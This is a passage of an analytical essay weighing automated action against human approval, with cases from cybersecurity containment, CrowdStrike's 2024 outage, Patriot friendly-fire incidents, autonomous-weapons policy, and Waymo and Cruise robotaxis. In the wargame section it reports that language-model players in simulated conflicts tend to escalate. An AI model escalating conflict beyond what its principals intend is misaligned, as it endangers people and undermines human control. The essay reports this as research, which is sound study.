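Staff can undo any of these actions, and isolation ends automatically after a set time. A firm can exempt particular machines or accounts, although Microsoft advises against it. An automated gate therefore decides whether to act, and people review the decision afterwards.

Microsoft gives a timed example from QNET, a direct-selling company. Defender isolated an infected computer 128 seconds after the first alert, and 102 of those seconds were spent deciding what to do. The attack began when the user opened a malicious file. Microsoft's timeline puts this between 08:30 and 09:22, but another part of its account puts it at about 09:23, when the alert came. If the timeline is right, the intruder may have had most of an hour before the alert.

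Microsoft doesn't say how long QNET's analysts would have taken, and no public body seems to have published a controlled comparison of automatic and analyst-approved containment. Roth's hour is about 28 times as long as 128 seconds, but his figure was for production systems, which are harder to switch off than one employee's computer.

Microsoft says at least 99% of its automatic containments are correct. This is a measure of precision, so it doesn't count the attacks the software misses. Microsoft also decides which containments count as correct.

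Whether 99% is good enough depends on the machine. Suppose an analyst needs an hour to check an alert, and the software isolates the machine in the meantime. If the alert was false, the firm loses an hour's use of the machine:

| | Cost of a false alarm | Average cost per containment at 99% precision | Average cost at 50% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop of an employee paid $90 an hour | $90 | 90 cents | $45 |
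| Server taking $1,000 a minute in orders | $60,000 | $600 | $30,000 |

For the laptop, isolating first makes sense even if half the alarms are false, because an intruder could easily do more than $45 of damage in an hour. For the server, isolating first makes sense only if the alarms are much more reliable or the threat is much worse. Microsoft currently limits automatic isolation to workstations, which fits this arithmetic.

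Defenders can speed up the other decisions without automating them. CISA advises organisations to name in advance the staff who may contain an attack, so that nobody has to find a manager at night. The NCSC recommends tripwires, such as fake files or credentials that no legitimate user would touch, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Tripwire alerts should rarely be false, so a firm might reasonably let them trigger the isolation of even an important server.

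### Why patches take 43 days

Patching delays are much longer. Verizon's annual breach report examined how over 13,000 organisations handled flaws that CISA knows attackers are using. The organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to patch one rose from 32 days to 43, according to CyberScoop. The NCSC wants organisations to patch within hours.

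Mandiant estimates that when attackers exploit a vulnerability, they now start, on average, seven days before the patch is released. Approving patches faster can't stop those early attacks, but it can protect organisations that the attackers haven't reached yet.

Approval probably accounts for only a small part of the 43 days, since the average wait for a weekly change board is three and a half days, or about 8%. The main cause of delay seems to be the amount of patching. The median number of these flaws that an organisation had to patch rose from 11 to 16 in a year, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*, and Verizon says there is often not enough time to patch them all. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* notes that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws, so the load has probably grown.

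A weekly board is far too slow for an organisation that does want to patch within hours, but a staged rollout is fast enough. Staff can run the patch on 1% of machines for two hours, then on 10% for four hours, and then install it on the rest, so it reaches every machine in about six hours. That is less than 1% of the current median time, and it gives staff a chance to notice if the patch is faulty.

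### How a security update crashed 8 million machines

On 19 July 2024 a faulty threat update from CrowdStrike caused more than 8 million Windows machines to crash and restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The company's security program, called the sensor, runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system. From there it can watch everything other programs do, but a fault there can crash the whole machine.

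CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) describes two kinds of update. New versions of the sensor went through automated and manual tests, then a staged rollout that began on CrowdStrike's own machines. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Threat updates, which tell the sensor what suspicious behaviour to look for, had no staged rollout, and the customer's choice of version didn't apply to them. CrowdStrike wanted them to arrive fast enough to keep up with attackers, and regarded them as data rather than code. Each one had to pass an automated gate called the Content Validator before release.

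CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains why this gate failed:

1. In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a new type of threat update to the sensor. Its definition listed 21 pieces of information for the sensor to compare with known attacks, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.
2. The tests and the first few updates of this type accepted any value for the 21st item, so the sensor never tried to read it.
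3. One of the updates on 19 July required a particular value there. The validator assumed that the sensor would supply all 21 items, and passed the file.
4. The sensor looked for the 21st item, read a part of memory that it shouldn't have, and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike says it released the file partly because earlier updates of this type had worked. But none of them had used the 21st item, so their success was no evidence that this one was safe. Loading the file on one ordinary Windows machine would very probably have revealed the fault.

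CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. The withdrawal protected machines that hadn't yet downloaded the file, but not those that had. Some of those stayed up long enough after a restart to download the corrected version. On the rest, the sensor started early and crashed Windows again before the download could finish, so someone had to delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, that person might also need a recovery key.

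CrowdStrike reversed the change in 78 minutes, but repairing its effects took more than a week. It introduced automated repairs on 22 July. Over 97% of sensors were back online by the evening of 24 July, and about 99% by 29 July.

### What a 1% first stage would have cost

CrowdStrike's faulty file is commonly estimated to have affected 8.5 million machines. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1% of them first, about 85,000 would have crashed. This assumes that its engineers would have noticed the fault before the next stage, which is very likely because the fault appeared quickly and 85,000 crashing machines are hard to miss. A first stage of one machine in 10,000 would have limited the damage to about 850 machines.

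The drawback is that the other 99% of customers get each new protection later. In this case the delay would have done very little harm, because the update was meant to gather information on possible new attack techniques. The sensor's other defences would have kept working in the meantime.

Whether a staged rollout is worth the delay for threat updates in general depends on how often they are faulty and how urgent they are. Suppose that one update in 10,000 would crash 8.5 million machines, costing $500 each, and that a two-hour first stage limits the crash to 1% of them. The stage then saves an average of about $420,000 per update. If a serious breach costs $5 million, the stage is worthwhile as long as the delay causes fewer than about one extra breach per 12 updates.

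That seems unlikely for routine updates, but an attack that is already spreading is different. If it breaches one more customer every hour until the update arrives, a two-hour delay costs $10 million. A five-minute first stage would cost about $417,000, so even in an emergency it would roughly pay for itself if the fault appeared within those five minutes.

After the outage, CrowdStrike began releasing threat updates in stages. Customers can now choose when and where to install them, so a hospital can wait for others to try an update first, though it will be protected later. CrowdStrike also began testing every new update of this kind, and on 27 July it deployed a check that would have caught the mismatch between 20 and 21 input fields. It fixed the sensor so that a similar mistake would no longer crash Windows, and hired two outside firms to review its code.

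CrowdStrike survived the outage. It had $4.0 billion in cash at the end of July 2024 and said it expected to be able to cover potential legal liabilities. Its statements about the outage don't include a customer retention rate, so they don't show how much business it lost. Its standard contracts limit its liability, which probably left customers with much of the cost. If CrowdStrike bore only a tenth of the damage in the example above, the two-hour stage would be worth about $42,000 to the company per update instead of $420,000.

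## Air defence and autonomous weapons: human decisions in seconds

Air defence is the strongest case for removing human approval, because a missile crew may have less than a minute to decide whether to fire at a weapon already in flight, and hesitating can get them killed. By comparison, a company whose network is under attack may have hours to decide whether to disconnect a server.

### What approval costs when a missile is coming

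In an invented example, a missile flies at one kilometre a second, and the defenders' radar detects it 60 kilometres away. Their interceptor flies just as fast and must hit the missile at least 10 kilometres away. The missile reaches that distance 50 seconds after detection, and the interceptor needs 10 seconds to get there, so it must launch within 40 seconds of detection. If the computer takes 10 seconds to classify the object, a person has 30 seconds to approve the launch.

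That is long enough to approve or reject a launch, but waiting leaves the defenders no time for a second attempt. An interceptor launched as soon as the computer has finished meets the missile 35 seconds after detection. If it misses, the battery has five seconds to launch another. If each interceptor hits 80% of the time, two attempts stop 96% of missiles and one attempt stops 80%. Waiting for approval therefore raises the share that gets through from 4% to 20%.

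The defenders could instead launch two interceptors together once a person approves. But that uses two interceptors per missile, compared with an average of 1.2 if they launch the second only after the first misses, so the battery runs out sooner.

Human approval works worst in a saturation attack, when more missiles arrive at once than people can assess. If 20 missiles arrive together and one person has 30 seconds to respond, at 10 seconds per missile, that person can approve only three launches, and the other 17 missiles get through even if every interceptor hits its target.

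### What the operator can stop

Patriot is the US Army's mobile system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), which draws on more than 35 years of research on how people work with such systems, describes two modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator vetoes it. The computer classifies the target in both modes, whereas in a fully manual weapon people would do that too.

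Missile defences such as Aegis, the system on many US warships, offer a similar choice, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation. The crew can run them in a basically autonomous mode, or have a person supervise and intervene when necessary.

A Patriot operator can also abort an interceptor in flight. In the example above, the first interceptor flies for 25 seconds, so an operator with a veto gets almost as long to think as one who must approve the launch, and the battery still has time for a second attempt. If the alarm is false and the operator notices in time, the battery loses only one interceptor.

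Hawley doubts that operators will notice an error, because people are very bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right and stepping in when it goes wrong. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the general in charge of Patriot training asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever its official mode.

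The Army adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, more crowded air, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles because they left too little time for a person to direct the engagement.

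### How a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

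The crew had about a minute to decide. They had few ways to discover the mistake:

| Possible check | Why it didn't reveal the mistake |
|---|---|
| Encrypted identification signal | The battery sent the request, but the Tornado's equipment didn't answer, probably because its power supply had failed |
| Unencrypted identification signal | The battery hadn't loaded the codes |
| Headquarters' picture of the airspace | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so the crew relied on a radio relay through another battery |
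| Waiting to see whether the target changed course | The Army trained crews to engage early and trust the system |

Even with the unencrypted codes, the battery might have received no reply, because there is no firm evidence that the Tornado responded to any identification request during its mission.

A person did decide to fire, but the crew knew little that the computer hadn't already taken into account, so their approval provided hardly any independent check. They had followed their rules, which allowed them to fire in self-defence.

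The inquiry found that if the Patriot crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. A delay would have helped in this case, but if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, the same delay could have killed the Patriot crew.

### How an order to get ready became an order to fire

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired. According to Hawley, batteries put their launchers on standby but left the computer in automatic mode, so it could fire only after someone readied a launcher.

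In April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's radar searched for the nonexistent missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The interceptor destroyed the jet and killed its pilot.

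US Central Command instead concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). On either account, involving several people did not prevent the mistake. In Hawley's version, the officer in effect gave approval without realising it, much as Knight Capital's engineers had turned on an old function by reusing its switch.

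An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor after launch. Hawley thinks this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

The Air Force then barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to get that approval, so the rule would probably have blocked many necessary launches along with mistaken ones. Iraq fired no more missiles, so nobody found out what harm the delay would have done. Hawley reports that similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

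Other changes were less drastic. An Army briefing recommended operating Patriot manually instead of automatically and not having batteries work alone, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Army also added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley says that the Army didn't make training substantially longer and that similar errors still occurred in tests of new software.

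Several of the remedies add no delay at the moment of firing. The British inquiry led to recommendations for an identification check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of identification failure. Narrower classification criteria and working communications would also have reduced the risk to the Tornado without delaying the Patriot crew.

### Nine missiles and two aircraft

Patriot also did the job the Army had sent it to do. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reports that batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The board counts eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Batteries did not engage another six missiles because of where they were going to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard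 Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

Patriot's two mistakes killed three people, so it saved lives overall if the nine missiles it intercepted would have killed more than three. But the automatic mode should be judged against a slower Patriot with extra checks, not against having no Patriot. Extra checks that saved all three airmen would have done more harm than good if they had let through one missile that killed ten soldiers, but they would have been well worth the delay if they had let none through. No one has published an estimate of how many of the nine interceptions would have failed with a longer check.

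The mistakes were rare per flight but not per engagement. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. Yet two of its 11 engagements, or 18%, hit friendly aircraft, because there were few enemy missiles and many friendly planes. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles at the defended areas instead of nine, the same two errors would have been about 0.2% of engagements.

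The best mode therefore depends on the war. The Defense Science Board said a largely automatic system would be needed against heavy missile attacks but suited Iraq poorly, and it recommended giving operators more control. A battery could switch modes when an attack begins, although the F/A-18 case shows the danger of an officer forgetting which mode is on.

Crews can also make such mistakes when automation plays little part. In December 2024, hours after Houthi forces in Yemen had launched drones and missiles at a US carrier group in the Red Sea, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two of the group's own F/A-18s. It hit one, whose crew ejected, and missed the other. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that Navy investigators called the incident entirely avoidable and blamed miscommunication and oversights. The ship's captain had lost awareness of the situation, and his team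 couldn't help him regain it.

In March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three US F-15Es during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived, according to a US Central Command statement reported by Salina Post (2026). Central Command was still investigating the cause at the time, so the incident isn't yet evidence for or against either mode.

### Whether the side that waits loses the war

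Some analysts apply the argument for automatic air defence to whole wars. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation expects an overwhelming advantage for the side that deploys many autonomous systems and completes Boyd's decision cycle faster than its enemy. If so, a country that requires human approval will lose to one that doesn't.

A small experiment gives this some support. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game about ground combat between US and Russian forces. Remotely operated vehicles did worse than fully autonomous ones because the enemy could easily exploit their weaknesses. The game's rules included jamming, which can cut the link between a vehicle and its operator. Vehicles with people on board didn't have the same disadvantages, so the problem seems to have been remote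 control more than human judgement. The designers also wrote the rules about what each vehicle could do, which may have shaped the result.

The usual reply, which the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz have helped develop, is that fast automated forces may start or widen a war that nobody wants. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* calls this the fear of "flash wars". One side's system misreads a movement and fires, the other's fires back, and each treats the other's response as a new attack. If a round takes one second, 60 rounds pass in the minute a commander spends finding out what happened.

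Speed also gives an advantage only over a slower enemy. If both sides remove human approval, neither gains speed relative to the other, but both run a higher risk of accidental war. Share traders have a similar problem, and a regulator solved part of it by making every broker run the same checks. No regulator can do that for rival armies, and each army would find it hard to verify what the other's software does. A country might therefore remove human approval even if it would prefer both sides to keep it.

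The reply is weaker for purely defensive weapons. An interceptor that destroys an incoming missile doesn't attack the other side's territory or troops, although one that hits a passing aircraft could still start a crisis. The risk is greater for weapons that can attack in response. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* uses a game-theoretic model of two major powers in a confrontation over a third country. It suggests that autonomous weapons may make war more likely, partly because they improve the chance of winning and reduce the economic cost. Neither effect requires an accident, so better checks on individual shots wouldn't remove them.

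### RAND's war game about thinking machines

RAND, a US research organisation, used a war game to explore whether decisions made at machine speed could accidentally escalate a conflict just as fast. The study's lead author, Yuna Wong, describes the scenario in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China was the dominant power in East Asia, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it. All sides had AI and autonomous weapons.

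In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's turn-by-turn account, China followed its AI's advice and sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which bewildered the American side. When the blockade failed, China began attacking shipping with submarines and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. It then shot down unmanned aircraft that were hunting its submarines. The United States and Japan responded by sinking a crewed submarine, which caused the first deaths. China fired missiles at their fleets, the fleets withdrew, and China declared victory.

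RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in its wargame. Players also signalled resolve by changing how much autonomy their weapons had, so removing human approval can be a threat before any weapon fires.

But speed explains only part of the Sasakawa account. The Americans were confused because they couldn't see why a machine had recommended the blockade, and they would have been just as confused if the machine had taken a week to decide. The first deaths followed a decision by the side that relied more on people. But that side also lost the initiative to China, so critics of human approval can use the game as evidence too.

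One game can't show how likely any of this is, because it could happen to produce an escalation that occurs in only one crisis in 20. RAND would need to run the scenario many times, with and without autonomous weapons, to measure how much difference the weapons make. The players' personalities and the designers' assumptions about future machines could also have affected the outcome.

Games played by language models are easier to repeat, but they haven't settled the question. An article in War on the Rocks suggests that AI players escalate because of the objectives a game gives them, not a general tendency. It acknowledges that three cases with a few runs each can't distinguish between these explanations.

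### What US policy requires

US policy doesn't require a person to approve every shot. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) says weapons must allow commanders and operators to use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, notes that this wording is unchanged from the earlier version. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises the new directive for missing an opportunity to clear up the old one's ambiguities.

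The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Senior officials must approve most such weapons twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces start using them. They check, among other things, that testing has been realistic and that operators can understand and switch off the system's functions. This gate may delay a new weapon, but it doesn't slow the weapon's response in battle. The deputy defence secretary can waive the approval requirement in cases of urgent military need.

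The directive exempts some weapons from this senior review, including systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle individually. An operator must supervise these systems and be able to stop them before they cause unacceptable damage. The systems may select only equipment as targets, not people. This exemption suits missile defence well, although the Tornado shootdown shows that a weapon meant for missiles can still kill people by mistake.

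The directive also requires controls that make clear which actions the operator must take and which the system will take by itself. The standby arrangement that led to the F/A-18's loss would have failed this requirement, because an officer could start an attack while believing the order only prepared for one.

### Attacks on people usually leave more time

The argument from missile defence doesn't carry over well to attacks on people. Defenders have to act before an incoming missile hits, but an army planning an attack can often choose when to strike. A wrongful death is also permanent, whereas an army that misses a target may get another chance.

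Suppose an army plans 1,000 strikes on individuals, and 50 would hit the wrong person. A ten-minute check catches half of these errors, but 5% of the correct targets get away during the delay. The check prevents 25 wrongful strikes and lets about 48 of the 950 correct targets escape. Whether that is worth it depends mostly on how many of the 48 the army can find again and what they do before then. Ten minutes may be too long if a target is about to launch a missile, but it will rarely matter if soldiers have been watching a building for days.

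The pressure to hurry may come from the army's own software instead of the enemy. If a program proposes 100 targets a day and a careful review of each takes 30 minutes, the army needs 50 hours of review a day, or seven people on eight-hour shifts. One person spending a minute on each target could review all 100 in under two hours, but would probably catch far fewer mistakes.

Jamming is a better reason for letting a weapon act without a person. An operator can't approve a drone's attack after losing contact with it, but can choose the target before launch and let the drone find it on its own. Directive 3000.09 classes such weapons as semi-autonomous and exempts them from senior review if an operator selects the individual target or specific group. Choosing a general type of target, such as a model of tank, isn't enough. The approval can still become outdated if civilians arrive after launch,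 so the directive requires weapons to finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended. A weapon that can't do this must end the attack or request further input from the operator.

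## Robotaxis: the records of Waymo and Cruise

Like a drone that has lost contact with its operator, a robotaxi (a self-driving taxi) must act safely when nobody is available to approve its next move. But the robotaxi's maker has no enemy and can usually choose when to release it.

Alphabet's Waymo and General Motors' Cruise faced that choice in San Francisco. Cruise won permission to charge for driverless rides there 14 months before Waymo, but lost its driverless permit after a collision in October 2023 and never brought the service back. Waymo now operates in 15 US cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The dates and crash records only partly support the apparent conclusion that the careful firm won.

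### The approvals a robotaxi needs

The company itself controls the first gate. Engineers test the car on closed courses, then on public roads with a trained operator at the wheel. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how Waymo compared the car's collisions at each level of severity with a benchmark for human drivers to judge whether the car could drive without the operator. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles with trained operators, enough to detect moderate or large differences in minor collisions. Severe collisions are much rarer, so Waymo had to rely more on other evidence to assess them.

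California adds two state approval gates. At one, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads. A company needs one permit to test with a safety driver, another to test without one, and a third to run a commercial service. Rules in the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) require a company to drive 50,000 miles at each test stage and to have a safety case, a structured argument that the car and its operations are safe.

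The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a robotaxi company may carry paying passengers. Its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains that CPUC staff check the company's plan for protecting passengers and leave road safety to the DMV. Cities have no veto, but a company needs the DMV's approval again before entering a new area, and the CPUC's too if the change materially affects the passenger plan.

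No other state sets a minimum number of test miles, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Completing California's minimum of 50,000 miles per stage is weak evidence that a car is safe. A car that injured somebody once every 500,000 miles on average would have a 90% chance of completing a stage without an injury, and a car four times as dangerous would still have a 67% chance. But the minimum doesn't add much delay either, since ten cars that each drive 100 miles a day would finish a stage in 50 days.

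### What happens when a car asks for help

In ambiguous situations, a Waymo car can send a question to a remote worker. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says these workers don't steer the cars or watch them continuously, and that the car can reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which provided over 400,000 rides a week.

Seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office. Waymo's staffing allows a rough upper estimate of its own rate. Seventy workers on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours a week, or one hour for every 34 rides. If each request takes two minutes, they could handle slightly less than one request per ride with no idle time. The true number is probably much lower, because cars would be left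 waiting in the road if the workers had no spare capacity.

The car has to handle emergencies by itself because even a quick answer from remote staff would come too late. A signal takes about 0.15 seconds each way between a car and Waymo's US staff. At 30 miles an hour, the car travels 13 feet during the round trip, and over 200 feet if the worker also needs five seconds to understand the scene. Remote approval therefore suits decisions that can wait, such as how to get around an unusual road closure. If nobody answers, the vehicle needs a safe default. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, says its trucks would do something like pull off the freeway (Aurora, 2026).

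A robotaxi that stops can still endanger other people. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals and sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that crossing was safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says these requests created a backlog and the delays added to congestion. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

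A power cut is an extreme case of the queueing problem from the first section, because many cars need help at once. Hiring enough workers for such a day would leave most of them idle on normal days. It would make more sense to let the cars cross dark signals without confirmation, if tests showed that they could do so safely. Stanford CIS adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, which a worker who handles one car at a time may struggle to fix.

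Remote workers also make mistakes. Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from one of them.

### Who was faster

Waymo removed the driver first. It opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, while Cruise began its driverless service in San Francisco in September 2021. The order was reversed for paid rides in San Francisco, as the dates in CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status* and its 2026 decision show:

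| Application to the CPUC | Filed | Approved | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise: paid driverless rides | 5 November 2021 | 2 June 2022 | 209 |
| Waymo: paid driverless rides | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 241 |
| Cruise: expanded service | 16 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 237 |
| Waymo: parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 42 |
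| Waymo: more of the Bay Area, including San José | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 |
| Waymo: more of Northern and Southern California, and a new vehicle | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 198 |

Cruise won permission to charge for driverless rides 434 days before Waymo, but it had applied 402 days earlier. The CPUC took only 32 days longer to approve Waymo's application, so the state's approval process explains very little of the gap.

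Waymo caused some of the delay even in the 2026 approval. It filed with the CPUC 68 days after the DMV approved the new areas. The CPUC later asked for more detail on how Waymo kept unaccompanied children out of its cars and protected riders during disruptions.

Cruise soon sought to expand well beyond San Francisco. It obtained permits for Phoenix in September 2022, began pursuing Austin, and explored Nashville, Japan and Dubai, according to an investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC. Waymo added Los Angeles in 2024 and didn't run its robotaxi service on California's freeways until November 2025.

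The firms' stated conditions for expanding don't show which firm was stricter. Paoletto says Waymo goes through closed-course trials and phased tests on public roads. General Motors told investors that safety would remain "the gating metric" for Cruise.

Early crash data are a better indication. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Waymo had fewer crashes per mile in San Francisco than human ride-hail drivers, and that Cruise had significantly more. But Waymo had driven only about a million miles without a driver, and Cruise about three-quarters of a million. Crash counts also don't show who caused the crashes.

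City agencies wanted a slower rollout, and in September 2023 they asked the CPUC to reconsider its approvals of both firms. SFMTA's *Application for Rehearing of Resolution TL-19144* objects that the approval set no limits on Waymo's service area, hours or number of cars and didn't require data on how often the cars obstructed streets.

### Cruise's collision and what it told regulators

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian who had entered a crossing against a red light. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, and the human driver fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. According to Cruise, its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her underneath.

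The software was trying to pull over, which is usually a sensible default after a minor scrape. But a car that has just hit a person and stopped no longer has to act quickly. Keeping it still until a remote worker approved any further movement would have blocked a lane for a minute or two. Requiring human approval at that point would have had little downside, though it would have been useless a few seconds earlier, when the car needed to brake.

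The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated what Cruise told officials, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the next morning. In meetings with regulators that day, Cruise's staff played or tried to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but they did not mention it. In three meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. Managers had been preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed Cruise for the first impact. The video they showed journalists ended before the Cruise car hit the woman.

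The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency, and suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that staff had set out to mislead regulators, but Cruise and General Motors had hired the firm, and it didn't interview the regulators. Smart Cities Dive reported that the Justice Department had opened its own investigation. That investigation ended in November 2024, when Cruise admitted it had submitted a false report.

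In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work. It cited the time and money needed to expand, as well as growing competition.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's staff have published peer-reviewed comparisons between its driverless cars and human drivers. The first covered 7.1 million miles and used police crash records as the human benchmark, adjusted for vehicle type, road type and unreported crashes. Waymo's rate of police-reported crashes was 55% lower than the benchmark, and its rate of crashes with any reported injury was 80% lower, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

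A later comparison covered 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that this comparison found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's researchers estimated an 85% reduction in crashes with suspected serious injuries (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%). The cars are very probably safer by this measure, but how much safer is uncertain.

The authors' employer stands to benefit from these results, but the crash counts are fairly easy to check because companies must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator. The human benchmark involves more judgement, but even if the true human injury rate were only half the benchmark, an 80% reduction would still be 60%.

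Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo also had 88% fewer insurance claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than human drivers in general. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

The record provides weaker evidence about deaths. If human drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles, an equally dangerous fleet would be expected to cause two in the 200 million miles Waymo had driven by February 2026, but would have a 14% chance of causing none. Most of Waymo's miles also came before its freeway service began, so they provide little evidence of how the cars behave at high speed.

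Total crashes can mislead too. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as its fleet grew, but its crash rate per mile has been falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

### Faults that returned after a fix

Waymo's freeway service has been much less impressive. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that Waymo paused it in May 2026 because cars had tried to drive through construction sites, then resumed in July. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* reports that a recall in June covered 3,871 vehicles after at least 13 incidents.

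On 5 November three more cars drove into a construction zone. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. The DMV banned Waymo from California's freeways on 11 November, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, and Waymo suspended freeway service elsewhere. It says the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

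Waymo had similar trouble with school buses. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* explains that the software was meant to avoid holding up buses, so a car that had stopped for one sometimes drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo updated the software in November 2025. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry a year later into whether the update had worked, because most of the violations came after it. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

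Because Waymo owns its cars, it can change the whole fleet quickly. After one car entered a flooded road on 20 April 2026, Waymo restricted the others the same day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. This control makes faults easier to correct and reduces the need for approval in advance. But the company also has to identify a fault's cause correctly, and Waymo, the example of caution in this comparison, seems to have returned to freeways before doing so.

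### Tesla and Baidu

Tesla entered the market much later, launching its robotaxis in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a human observer in the front seat (Techdirt, *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis*, 2025). By October 2026, NHTSA put the fleet at about 1,000 cars (Lambert, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, 2026).

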